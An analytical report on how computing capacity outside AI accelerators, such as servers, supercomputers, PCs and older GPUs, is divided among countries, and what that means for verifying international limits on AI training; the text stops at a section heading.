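# How computing capacity outside AI accelerators is divided among countries

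## What computing capacity outside AI accelerators is, and why its location matters

Computing capacity is the amount of arithmetic that a set of computers can do in a given time. Companies that develop AI get nearly all of theirs from AI accelerators, which are chips built or sold mainly for training and running AI models in data centres. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers of these chips had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025.

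Most of the world's computers contain no AI accelerator. They include web servers, many scientific supercomputers, laptops, games consoles and ageing graphics cards. In principle these machines can also do the arithmetic of AI training, but more slowly and at greater cost. AI policy can usually ignore them, but not if governments agree to limit AI training and check compliance by counting accelerators, because a state might then hold a good deal of uncounted capacity.

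### The units

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure the total computation in a task, such as a training run, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s). The usual unit for very large machines is the exaflop/s, which is 10^18 FLOP/s, or the combined peak speed of a little over a thousand H100s.

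The 989 figure applies only to FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Scientific simulations usually need FP64, which uses 64 bits, because small rounding errors accumulate over a long calculation. AI training can use less precise numbers, and Epoch AI reports that the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, so a processor rated at 1 in FP64 might be rated at 4 in FP16, or higher if it has special circuits for short formats. Comparing a supercomputer's rating with an AI chip's therefore requires knowing which format each rating used.

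No training run reaches its chips' peak speed, because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes 50% utilisation for H100s and calls that realistic but optimistic. H100s are designed for this work, so applying the same figure to a hall of office servers would require separate evidence.

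To add up the capacity of different machines, analysts convert it into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 226,324 of Nvidia's older A100s, from one quarter of 2022, into 71,362 H100-equivalents, or 0.32 each. The measure of speed varies between sources. Scher and colleagues use FP16 speed, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of accelerator shipments, uses 8-bit operations. Epoch argues that the choice rarely matters among AI chips because their speed tends to scale inversely with the number of bits in the format.

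How operations are counted matters more outside accelerators. The draft treaty also lets inspectors weight each operation by its number of bits, a measure called total processing performance, which US export rules use too. A supercomputer that does one exaflop/s in FP64 is equivalent to about 1,000 H100s if every operation counts equally, and about 4,000 if operations are weighted by length. The higher number is fair if the machine runs four times faster in FP16 than in FP64, but some processors do not. The choice of measure can therefore change a national total by a factor of four, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

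### Four classes and some awkward chips

Non-accelerator compute is the capacity in servers, supercomputers and personal devices that does not come from current AI accelerators. It falls into four classes.

General-purpose servers run websites, databases and company software on central processing units (CPUs). A CPU has relatively few, flexible cores, while an accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units. Each server is slow by AI standards, but there are very many of them. Supercomputers connect thousands of processors with a fast network to work on one problem. Many newer ones contain accelerators, so only part of the world's supercomputing capacity counts as capacity outside AI accelerators.

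Personal computers and games consoles are another class. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, which seems to overstate what most PCs can do. Codesota's hardware price list, *Silicon, priced honestly* (2026), gives 209.5 TFLOP/s in FP16 for Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, and 165.2 for its predecessor, the RTX 4090. Both cards fall within MIRI's range, but the RTX 3090, a top card of 2020, falls well outside it, and an ordinary office laptop has no such card.

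The last class is legacy GPUs, the graphics and data-centre chips from generations before those a treaty would count. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip from which Nvidia's accelerators descend.) Which chips are legacy therefore depends on the treaty. If it listed only the H100 and its successors, every A100 would be a legacy GPU. By Epoch AI's figures, the H100 of 2022 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, or roughly a hundred times as much per chip. Old GPUs nonetheless stay in service. Epoch found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, after which the chip goes on doing other work. Epoch's sales database does not count the earlier stock, because it begins in 2022 for Nvidia and later for other designers.

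Some chips don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by two physical features: a large amount of high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked beside the processor) and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. The hard-to-classify chips differ in which of these features they have.

AMD's MI300A combines CPU cores and a GPU in one package, and AMD sells it largely for scientific supercomputers. It belongs with the accelerators regardless of how buyers use it, because nearly all of its arithmetic comes from the GPU, which is closely related to AMD's MI300X accelerator. Counting it as a CPU would wrongly add a large amount of AI capacity to the non-accelerator total.

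Fujitsu's A64FX, the processor in the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, is a CPU with many cores, each with wide vector units that apply one instruction to several numbers at once. It has high-bandwidth memory but no matrix circuits or GPU, so it counts as non-accelerator compute regardless of how many are installed in one building.

Gaming cards are the hardest chips to classify. An RTX 5090 has matrix circuits but no high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia sells it for games, so by purpose it is non-accelerator compute. Codesota, which counts some chips more generously than others, puts its speed at about a fifth of an H100's. It is also some ten times faster than a P100, which Nvidia sold to data centres. A definition based on purpose will therefore exempt the RTX 5090 and may cover the slower P100. The alternative is to measure capacity and ignore purpose, as MIRI's draft largely does.

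### How a treaty leaves capacity uncovered

Uncovered compute is capacity that a given treaty does not require a state to declare or submit to monitoring. It only partly overlaps with non-accelerator compute. A treaty with a size threshold may exempt eight H100s at a university, although they are accelerators, and may require a state to declare a supercomputer that has none.

Proposals differ on which computing hardware an agreement would cover. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected negotiators to name certain chips as AI chips and exclude the rest, as US export controls do. That would leave all four classes uncovered. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set the boundary by scale and cover only computing on the order of thousands of high-end AI chips running for months, because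 a much lower threshold would mean intruding on consumer hardware. They also avoid defining "large-scale" by today's leading chips, since this year's industrial hardware may later be consumer hardware.

MIRI's draft sets a far lower threshold. It would require states to register every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of AI chips or a networked cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of speed (15,824 TFLOP/s) or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so the threshold is about a millionth of the total. Each party would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Some clusters would exceed the memory limit but not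 the speed limit. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so 41 of them in one room would exceed the memory limit, but it would take 76 to exceed the speed limit.

Besides the cluster rule, Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's 2026 summary gives the same numbers. The limits are strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* attributes the choice to fundamental uncertainty about how much training is dangerous. The cluster threshold follows from the training limits, since 16 H100s would need about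 two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The draft leaves nearly all personal computers and consoles uncovered, because few people own anything close to 16 H100-equivalents. It lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of covered clusters, and it also covers legacy GPUs when enough of them share a site.

It is unclear whether the draft covers general-purpose servers. Scher and colleagues concede that "there isn't a bright line that distinguishes AI chips from non-AI chips", and say that any cluster above the threshold needs monitoring if its owner could configure it to train or run AI. Taken literally, that includes a large hall of ordinary servers. But the operative article refers to AI chips and asks states to avoid housing them with non-AI hardware, which implies that the non-AI hardware is outside the declared sites. Another article leaves the sale of advanced non-AI chips between parties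 unrestricted. The draft leaves the precise definition of an AI chip to an annex that has not been written. Until it is, the prudent assumption for an estimate is that general-purpose servers are not covered.

Computing capacity outside AI accelerators can matter even if it is small beside that of the accelerators, whose total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 by Stanford HAI's count. Writing about older AI chips that a treaty might fail to track, Scher and colleagues argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which growth in the monitored stock does not reduce. The same reasoning applies to any hardware that can train a model.

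Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year. Five years at that pace would cut the requirement by a factor of more than 200. They warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and in response they propose banning much AI research. To the extent that the ban failed, capacity that is harmless when the treaty takes effect would not stay harmless.

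### Why the split between states matters

The location of computing capacity matters because a treaty binds states, and a state would be the one to break it. Suppose the world's uncovered compute came to 190,000 H100-equivalents. If it were spread evenly over 190 countries, each would have 1,000, which is still more than sixty times MIRI's cluster threshold. A government could use more than its own share only if others joined in, and each partner could expose the rest. If all of it were in one country, a single government could decide to use it. These two situations call for different inspections and raise different worries, but a world total doesn't show which one exists.

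Location also determines which rules apply. Under MIRI's draft, an ordinary server chip made with modern technology could move freely between two member states, but selling it to a non-member would require authorisation.

The division of accelerators among countries is fairly well known. Epoch AI counted about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15% in China as of May 2025, with marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, from October 2026, uses customs records and Chinese production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

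The fall from 15% to 10% does not necessarily mean that China's share shrank, because the two figures come from different methods. The older figure comes from a database of known clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data for its own comparison, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A cluster's location also does not show who uses it, because customers reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*).

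Estimates of China's share of AI accelerators, the best-studied part of the world's computing, range from 5% to 15%, so estimates for other computing are unlikely to be more precise. There is also little reason to expect other computing to be divided among countries in the same way. The American share of accelerators reflects purchases by a handful of very large companies, and US export controls have held down China's share. Laptops and office servers are found wherever people and firms can afford them. Japan has only a small share of accelerators but owns Fugaku, one of the world's leading supercomputers.

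## What it means for a state to hold computing capacity

Estimates of China's share of AI accelerators differ partly because some count chips on Chinese soil and others count chips that Chinese companies own. Neither method counts the chips those companies rent abroad. Figures for ordinary servers and supercomputers have the same problem.

A state can have computing capacity in four senses. The machines may be on its territory (location). Its companies or public bodies may own them (ownership). Its companies and residents may run programs on them, often by renting them remotely (use). Its government may be able to assign them to a task of its choosing (command).

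Analysts usually measure location or ownership, because buildings, customs records and company accounts provide public evidence. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database, for example, credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them and does not cover their location. Use is harder to measure because it is mostly a commercial secret. Command is harder still, because it depends on the law, how readily companies obey and how far a government would go to make them.

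A treaty inspector mainly needs to know where machines are, because inspectors have to enter buildings and need the host state's permission. Counting by location also assigns each machine to one state, so national declarations add up to a world total. If states counted by ownership or use instead, a jointly owned or rented machine could appear in two declarations or in none. Ownership is still a useful cross-check, because the company that runs a data centre knows what is in it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, take up an earlier proposal that such companies keep records for governments and verify what AI developers do.

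A government that wanted to evade the treaty would need command of the machines for as long as a training run lasts. It helps if the machines are in the country or owned by domestic firms, but a government can have both advantages and still be unable to use the capacity.

### Where the four measures disagree

Ireland has a great deal of computing capacity for a country of five million people if capacity is counted by location, but most of it is American-owned. Data centres used 23% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. KPMG's *The value of data centres to Ireland* (2026) attributes about 1,350 of the country's 1,543 megawatts of data centre IT capacity in 2024 to hyperscale sites, the very large ones that cloud and internet companies run. Baxtel's *Ireland Colocation and Data Centre Market*, a commercial directory,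 lists about 820 megawatts for Amazon, 243 for Microsoft and 166 for Meta.

Ireland and the United States both have a claim to command an Amazon data center in Ireland, because international law, as Richardson and colleagues explain, lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad. The two governments have already faced this problem with stored data. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court to Hear Digital Privacy Case* (2018) recounts a dispute over whether a US warrant could make Microsoft hand over emails from a server in Ireland. Congress settled it with the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is. Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control*, points out that the test is now the provider's control rather than the data's location.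 But the Act is about data, and a power to obtain a customer's emails from Ireland is much narrower than a power to make Amazon run a government's training job there.

China and the host country both have some power over a Chinese company's servers in Singapore or Malaysia. Chinese law, like American law, obliges companies to answer government requests for data stored abroad, as Richardson and colleagues note. The Chinese government could also put pressure on the company's headquarters and staff in China, and the host government could close the site.

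Renting further separates capacity measured by location from capacity measured by use. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to Nvidia's Blackwell chips by renting computing power from a Malaysia-based company, according to Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026). The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* identifies the supplier as Aolani Cloud and describes a plan for about 36,000 chips, with hardware costs above $2.5 billion. Those chips would count as Malaysia's by location and China's by use. They are accelerators, which a treaty would presumably count, but companies rent ordinary servers in the same way.

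Several governments can fund a supercomputer together. The European Union buys some jointly with its members through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. One of these, LUMI, is in Kajaani, Finland. The Union paid about half the cost, and a group of countries, including non-members Norway and Switzerland, paid the rest. In statistics by location, LUMI counts as Finnish, although researchers across Europe use it. Only Finland's police could enter the building. If Finland took the machine over, its partners would find out quickly because their researchers would lose access.

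Private PCs are mostly located, owned and used in the same country, but that country's government does not command most of them. A French household's gaming computer is in France, and a French resident owns it and decides what it runs. The French government commands the machines in its ministries and armed forces. To use the others, it would have to requisition them publicly from millions of households and firms under emergency powers. A national total for PCs is therefore an upper limit on what a government could use, and how close it could come to that limit depends more on politics than on hardware.

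### What the cloud-region studies found

The most systematic evidence on location and ownership comes from counts of cloud regions. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres in one area, from which a provider sells computing. Customers choose a region from a public list that shows which chips each region offers, so outsiders can compile these lists.

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, surveyed the cloud regions of six providers in October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. It counted 187 regions in 39 countries and found at least one of five Nvidia chips in 101 of them. The other 86 presumably consist mostly of ordinary servers, although the census left out Google's own AI chips. China's regions relied largely on the V100, a 2017 chip that a treaty might well treat as a legacy GPU. No region in China offered an H100, while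 eight in the United States did.

The method's main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it does not show how many machines a region contains. Ireland has three regions and Indonesia has five, but Indonesia does not necessarily have more servers. The researchers also interviewed ten experts. None would or could give numbers, but they generally agreed that American regions were likely to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere, so counting regions probably understates the American lead.

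The same researchers, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, then added ownership in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), which separates three levels: how much AI computing stands on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's vendors supplied the chips. The third affects future supply more than existing stock, because a state that loses access to new chips keeps the ones it has. The paper's census covers nine providers with about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that it found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI accelerators. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the division by owner.

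| What the researchers counted | United States | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cloud regions by location, 2023 | 27 | 36 | 29 |
| Regions with a listed Nvidia chip by location, 2023 | 22 | 27 | 9 |
| Regions with AI accelerators by location, later census | 26 | 22 | 27 |
| Regions with AI accelerators by owner, later census | 87 | 39 | 6 (all European providers) |

In the later census, the European Union ranks first in AI-equipped regions by location and last by ownership. The totals imply that American companies run at least 61 such regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies at least 17 outside China. At least 21 of the 27 regions in the European Union belong to companies based outside it. The two censuses cover different providers, so the European Union's rise from 9 to 27 is not a reliable measure of growth.

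The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has adopted the approach for its own statistics. Its *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* sets out the method, and its *AI compute* describes an automated version that queries providers' systems for each availability zone, a subdivision of a region. It sorts chips into four tiers. The A100 is in the top tier, the V100 is rated fit for adjusting and running models but not training them, and the P100 is rated unfit for any AI work. These ratings are a poor guide to what a determined state could do, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s in 2020.

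Richardson and colleagues weighted data centre projects by value instead. They collected 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the value. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5% of the value, and those run by other domestic operators for 11%. The researchers could not identify an operator for the remaining 36%.

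They use this to estimate how much of the world's capacity the US government could claim authority over. They take 54% as the share inside the United States and add 48% of the remaining 46%, which gives 76%. This figure is very rough. The 54% comes from Synergy Research Group's survey of hyperscale data centres, so it leaves out universities, company server rooms and PCs. The calculation also treats projects without a known operator as outside US authority. If those projects had the same mix of operators as the rest, the total would approach 90%. Missing data on China, however, makes the estimate too high. The researchers also stress that a legal claim does not necessarily bring control.

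### One European Union or 27 states, and how much of China

The European Union's rank depends heavily on whether it counts as one holder. In the 2023 census, its members' cloud regions add up to 29, behind China's 36 and ahead of the United States' 27. The published table lists 34 for the Union, but the extra five match Indonesia's entry in every column, so this looks like a spreadsheet error. Counted separately, Germany and Italy have the most regions of any member, with five each. That puts them behind Australia, India and Japan, with nine each, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Singapore, with six each.

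"Europe" can cover more than the European Union. Including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Norway raises the total to 39, more than mainland China's. The World Bank's *Compute*, a chapter of a 2025 report on digital progress, uses a still wider region, "Europe and Central Asia", which includes Russia and Turkey. Anyone who mistook that region for the European Union would count Russia's supercomputers as the EU's.

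For questions of evasion, the EU is better counted as 27 states than as one. The European Commission has no police or army to take over a data centre, so any joint effort would depend on the member governments. European firms also don't own much of the computing capacity located in Europe. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) gives Amazon, Microsoft and Google 70% of the regional cloud market. Governments are trying to change this. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many countries now insist on full operational control of the clouds they use, and in some cases on majority local ownership. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of required European ownership and localisation. Such rules could shift ownership towards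 Europe, but the power to take over a data centre would stay with the member states.

China's total also depends on which territories are counted. The most detailed official figures come from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021) leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and it counts servers but not PCs or phones. In the cloud census, Hong Kong had six regions and Taiwan had one. Adding Hong Kong's would raise China's total from 36 to 42 and put it back ahead of the wider Europe.

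If a state's computing capacity is what its government can command, an estimate for China should include Hong Kong and Macau, over which Beijing has authority. CAICT's shares therefore probably understate China a little, since CAICT builds its world total from global server shipments, which presumably include Hong Kong's. Taiwan belongs in a separate row because it has its own government, which Beijing does not command.

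### Whether remote access can replace physical control

One could argue that computers a state owns abroad should not count toward its capacity. A government cannot send its officials into a building in another country, and the host can cut the power, seize the machines or admit inspectors. Lehdonvirta and colleagues similarly point out that a state may write laws for computers abroad, but that these laws are difficult to enforce and other states may contest them. On this view, a treaty could assign every machine to the country that hosts it, regardless of who owns it.

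Training a model on a computer does not require physical access to it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and notes that the company owns very little of the hardware it uses. Computing capacity is also routinely rented across borders, and the World Bank credits the United States with 87% of the world's cloud computing exports. A state with few servers of its own can therefore use a great many for as long as it has a contract.

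Remote access is more useful to a government evading the treaty in some host states than in others. A training run lasts weeks or months, and the operator or the host state can stop it at any point. If the host has joined the treaty and admits inspectors, a foreign tenant gains little. If the host has not joined or does not care about compliance, remote access is nearly as good as possessing the hardware for as long as the two governments stay on good terms.

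Computers on a state's own territory are more dependable than capacity rented abroad. A foreign owner can withdraw its staff and lock its accounts, but the hardware stays in the country, and ordinary servers run widely available software. The computing capacity on a state's territory is therefore the best starting estimate of what its government could command. Capacity rented abroad is an uncertain addition, and privately owned PCs should be counted at well below their full capacity.

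## General-purpose servers by country

No one counts all the world's general-purpose servers. Market researchers know roughly how many ship each year, but owners seldom disclose when they retire one. CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, estimates the world total and is one of very few bodies that also publish national shares. It measures what it calls basic compute, the combined peak FP32 speed of general-purpose servers, and counts AI servers and supercomputers separately.

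The world's servers had a combined speed of 497 EFLOPS in 2023, with 36% in the United States and 28% in China, according to CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024 年）* (2025), a yearly "blue book" on computing power. These figures are old, but they are CAICT's newest and analysts still rely on them. *全球重点区域算力竞争态势分析报告（2025年）* (2025), a survey of computing by region from the Chinese industry association 中国通信工业协会数据中心委员会, took its world total from CAICT.

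CAICT works from sales rather than from machines in use:

basic compute = the sum, over the last six years, of (servers shipped that year × average speed of a server that year)

CAICT counts each server for six years, starting with the year it ships, because asset allocation standards give six years as a server's usual service life. The method hasn't changed since the first edition in 2021, so the results should be comparable from year to year. The 2021 column below uses the world total from CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022).

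| Basic compute (FP32) | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, EFLOPS | 313 | 369 | 497 |
| United States, share | 43% | 37% | 36% |
| United States, EFLOPS | 135 | 137 | 179 |
| China, stated share | 26% | 26% | 28% |
| China, EFLOPS | 77 | 95 | 140 |
| All others, EFLOPS | 101 | 137 | 178 |

The American amounts are CAICT's estimate of the US share multiplied by its world total. For China, CAICT published the amounts for 2020 and 2023. The 2021 amount is calculated back from the 2023 amount using CAICT's growth rates of 26% for 2022 and 17% for 2023.

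### What lies behind the Chinese figure

According to CAICT, China's 140.4 EFLOPS in 2023 came from 21.9 million servers shipped over six years, or about 6.4 TFLOP/s per server. This is plausible because a server with two 24-core Intel processors, running at 2.2 GHz and doing 64 FP32 operations per core per clock cycle, has a peak speed of 6.8 TFLOP/s.

The average per server also rises at a plausible rate. CAICT counted 19.6 million Chinese servers shipped in the six years to 2021, which works out to 4.9 TFLOP/s each. An increase from 4.9 to 6.4 TFLOP/s in two years is growth of about 15% a year. In the first edition of its report, CAICT equated one EFLOPS with 250,000 mainstream two-processor servers, or 4 TFLOP/s each, which fits the same trend.

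About 155 servers running at 6.4 TFLOP/s each would match the peak speed of one H100, and nearly 2,500 would reach the 16 H100-equivalents at which MIRI's draft treaty would require registration. The world's general-purpose servers total 497 EFLOPS, or about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which is some 3% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts in AI chips.

This conversion treats an FP32 operation on a server as equal to an FP16 operation on an H100. It suits most of the servers in CAICT's 2023 total but will suit later ones less well. Since 2023, Intel has built matrix circuits into its main server processors, and each core can now do 1,024 16-bit operations per cycle, sixteen times its FP32 rate. On paper, a server with two such 56-core processors has almost a quarter of an H100's speed, although its memory is far too slow to supply data at that rate in most training work. An FP32 total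 leaves out this 16-bit capacity, so it will understate the AI capacity of ordinary servers more each year as these machines replace older ones.

The number of servers is easier to check than their speed. CAICT also quotes China's National Data Administration, which counted more than 25 million servers in use in data centres at the end of 2023. CAICT's own method gives 23 million in total, made up of 21.9 million general-purpose servers and 1.1 million AI servers. The official count is about 9% higher, even though it covers only data centres and CAICT's shipment data include machines that went to offices and factories.

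The simplest explanation is that some Chinese owners keep their servers for more than six years. These extra machines add little capacity because they are old. Three million of them at 4 TFLOP/s each would add 12 EFLOP/s to China's 140.

Service life matters more if it differs between countries. If new servers get 15% faster each year and sales are steady, counting eight years of shipments instead of six raises a country's total by about 19%, and counting four years lowers it by about 25%. If Chinese owners kept servers for eight years and everyone else for six, China would have about 167 EFLOPS, close to the 179 in the United States. CAICT assumes six years for every country, so its shares can't reflect such a difference.

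CAICT may also assume that servers have the same average speed in every country. If servers worldwide ran at the Chinese average, 497 EFLOPS would correspond to about 78 million machines, or 13 million a year for six years. World shipments were 12 million in 2023 and about 15 million in 2022, based on the 21% fall CAICT reports for 2023. These numbers are close enough to 13 million to suggest that CAICT's figure for China's share of computing capacity is little more than China's share of servers sold. In that case, the figure would be too high if Chinese buyers choose cheaper machines than American cloud companies do, and too low if they choose faster ones.

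Sales in a single year are a poor guide to how many servers a country has. China bought 3.9 million general-purpose servers in 2023, and its share of world shipments rose from about a quarter in 2022 to about a third. Its purchases grew by only 1%, but buyers elsewhere cut their orders by more than a quarter after a very large year.

### Why the American share for 2020 is probably wrong

The series has a small error for China and a larger one for the United States. CAICT reports that China had 77 of the world's 313 EFLOPS in 2020 and gives its share as 26%, but the correct figure is 24.6%. The difference is too large to be due to rounding, though it changes little.

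The American figures are harder to accept. If the American share fell from 43% of 313 EFLOPS to 37% of 369 EFLOPS, American server capacity grew by about 1% in 2021, while capacity in the rest of the world grew by 30%. Rounding cannot explain this, because even the most favourable unrounded shares would put American growth at only 4%.

Under CAICT's formula, a country's total rises by the capacity it buys in the new year, minus the capacity it bought in the year that drops out. With new servers 15% faster each year, a country's total would grow by 15% a year if it always bought the same number of servers. For the American total to grow by 1% in 2021, buyers would have had to buy about half as many servers that year as in each of the previous six.

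Nothing suggests that they did. CAICT itself reported in 2021 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were together investing more than $25 billion a quarter, mostly in very large data centres. World spending on rented cloud infrastructure rose by 36% that year, according to figures CAICT quotes from the market research firm IDC. From 2021 to 2023, CAICT's total for the United States grew by about 14% a year, almost exactly the rate that steady buying would produce.

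CAICT more likely changed how it assigned machines to types or to countries. Its 2020 figures for AI hardware also look odd. They put China at 52% of the world's AI compute and the United States at only 19%, but by 2023 CAICT had the United States ahead, 43% to 33%. The first edition derived AI compute from shipments of accelerator chips, and the next one derived it from shipments of AI servers. If the first edition counted many American AI machines as ordinary servers, the American share would have been too high for servers and too low for AI.

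CAICT may also have counted some American-owned servers abroad as American at first and later assigned them to their host countries. Europe's share of all compute rose from 11% to 14% in the year the American server share fell. The first edition's ranking of 21 countries by total compute gives this idea some support. It includes Poland, Singapore and Indonesia but not Ireland, where American companies run many data centres, and this omission is hard to explain if the ranking is by location. CAICT also discussed the national shares partly in terms of how well each country's companies sell abroad, which has no bearing on where servers are.

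Whatever the cause, the shares for 2021 and 2023 are consistent with each other, but the 43% for 2020 fits neither. It is better to disregard that figure than to infer that the American share fell. If the true American share in 2020 was already about 37%, American capacity grew by 18% in 2021, in line with world capacity.

### Europe and Japan

CAICT doesn't publish Europe's or Japan's share of general-purpose servers. Its figures for Europe (11%, 14% and 15% in 2020, 2021 and 2023) and Japan (6%, 5% and 4% in the same years) are shares of all compute, including AI servers, which made up 63% of the world total by 2023. Europe's 15% therefore mostly reflects its share of AI hardware.

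CAICT's other figures for 2023 allow a rough estimate of Europe's and Japan's shares of general-purpose server capacity. The United States and China together had 72% of all computing capacity, and Europe had 15%, a little over half of the remaining 28%. The United States and China had 64% of general-purpose server capacity, leaving 36% for other countries. If Europe had the same proportion of that remainder, its share was about 19%, or 96 EFLOPS. The same calculation gives Japan about 5%, or 26 EFLOPS.

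The proportion may differ between servers and AI hardware. Europe's companies and public offices buy many ordinary servers and few accelerators, which would put its server share above 19%. Japan's large corporate sector might similarly raise its server share. CAICT's "Europe" presumably includes countries outside the European Union. EU members had about three-quarters of Europe's cloud regions in the 2023 cloud census, and applying that fraction to the 19% gives the EU about 14%.

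### Estimates after 2023

The market research firm Frost & Sullivan (2026) puts the world's general-purpose compute in 2024 at 760.3 EFLOPS and China's at 170.0, or 22% of the total. It gives no figure for the United States. The figures appear in the industry overview of a draft Hong Kong prospectus. The company seeking the listing, which sells AI servers, paid 600,000 yuan for the research.

The six-point fall in China's share in a single year in these figures may come from a change in data source rather than a real decline. Frost & Sullivan's figures for 2023 are identical to CAICT's, 497.0 EFLOPS for the world and 140.4 for China, and its figures for earlier years are close, so it probably took its historical data from CAICT. Its world total then jumps by 53% in the first year for which there was no CAICT figure to use.

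This jump more likely reflects a change of source or definition, since real purchases could hardly have produced it. If buyers took 12 million servers in 2024, as many as in 2023, the new machines would have needed to average 22 TFLOP/s each to add 263 EFLOPS, even if nobody retired an old one. A server with two 96-core AMD processors, a top-end machine in 2023, has a peak of only about 15 TFLOP/s.

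The Chinese figure for 2024, 170 EFLOPS, is better supported. It implies growth of 21% in a year, and IDC and the server maker Inspur put the growth of China's general-purpose compute at 20.6%, according to the journalist 谷业凯 (Gu Yekai). China's industry ministry, which counts differently, counted 280 EFLOPS in total at the end of 2024, including 90 for AI, as the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) reported. The remaining 190 EFLOPS are not far from 170, given that they include supercomputers. If the world total kept growing at 16% a year, as it did from 2021 to 2023, it reached about 577 EFLOPS in 2024, and China's share was about 29%.

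Recent growth in Chinese capacity has come more from faster chips than from additional servers. Chinese buyers bought 4.73 million servers in 2025, including 761,000 AI servers, according to an industry report described by the business news outlet Yicai (2026). The other 3.97 million were only 2% more than the general-purpose servers that CAICT counted for 2023. Frost & Sullivan forecast 204 EFLOPS of general-purpose compute for China in 2025, which is plausible if each year's servers are still much faster than the ones they replace.

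Yicai also reports that China had 21% of the world's computing power in 2025. That figure covers all compute, most of it AI hardware, so it doesn't show whether China's server share has changed from 28%.

### Why secure internet servers are a different measure

The World Bank also counts "secure internet servers" by country, a statistic that is easy to confuse with computing capacity. By that count, the United States had 50% of the world total in 2024, well above CAICT's 36%.

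The World Bank counts digital certificates rather than machines. Websites use these certificates to prove their identity and encrypt their traffic. The internet company Netcraft scans the web for them, and the World Bank reports the number of distinct, publicly trusted certificates found in each country.

One computer that hosts a thousand small shops' websites can add a thousand to the count, while a bank's thousand internal database servers may add nothing because none of them faces the public. The count also doesn't measure speed, so an old machine with one website counts as much as a new one with 200 cores. The American 50% shows that the world's websites are disproportionately hosted in the United States, but it isn't evidence that CAICT's figure for the American share is too low.

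### Checking the shares against electricity

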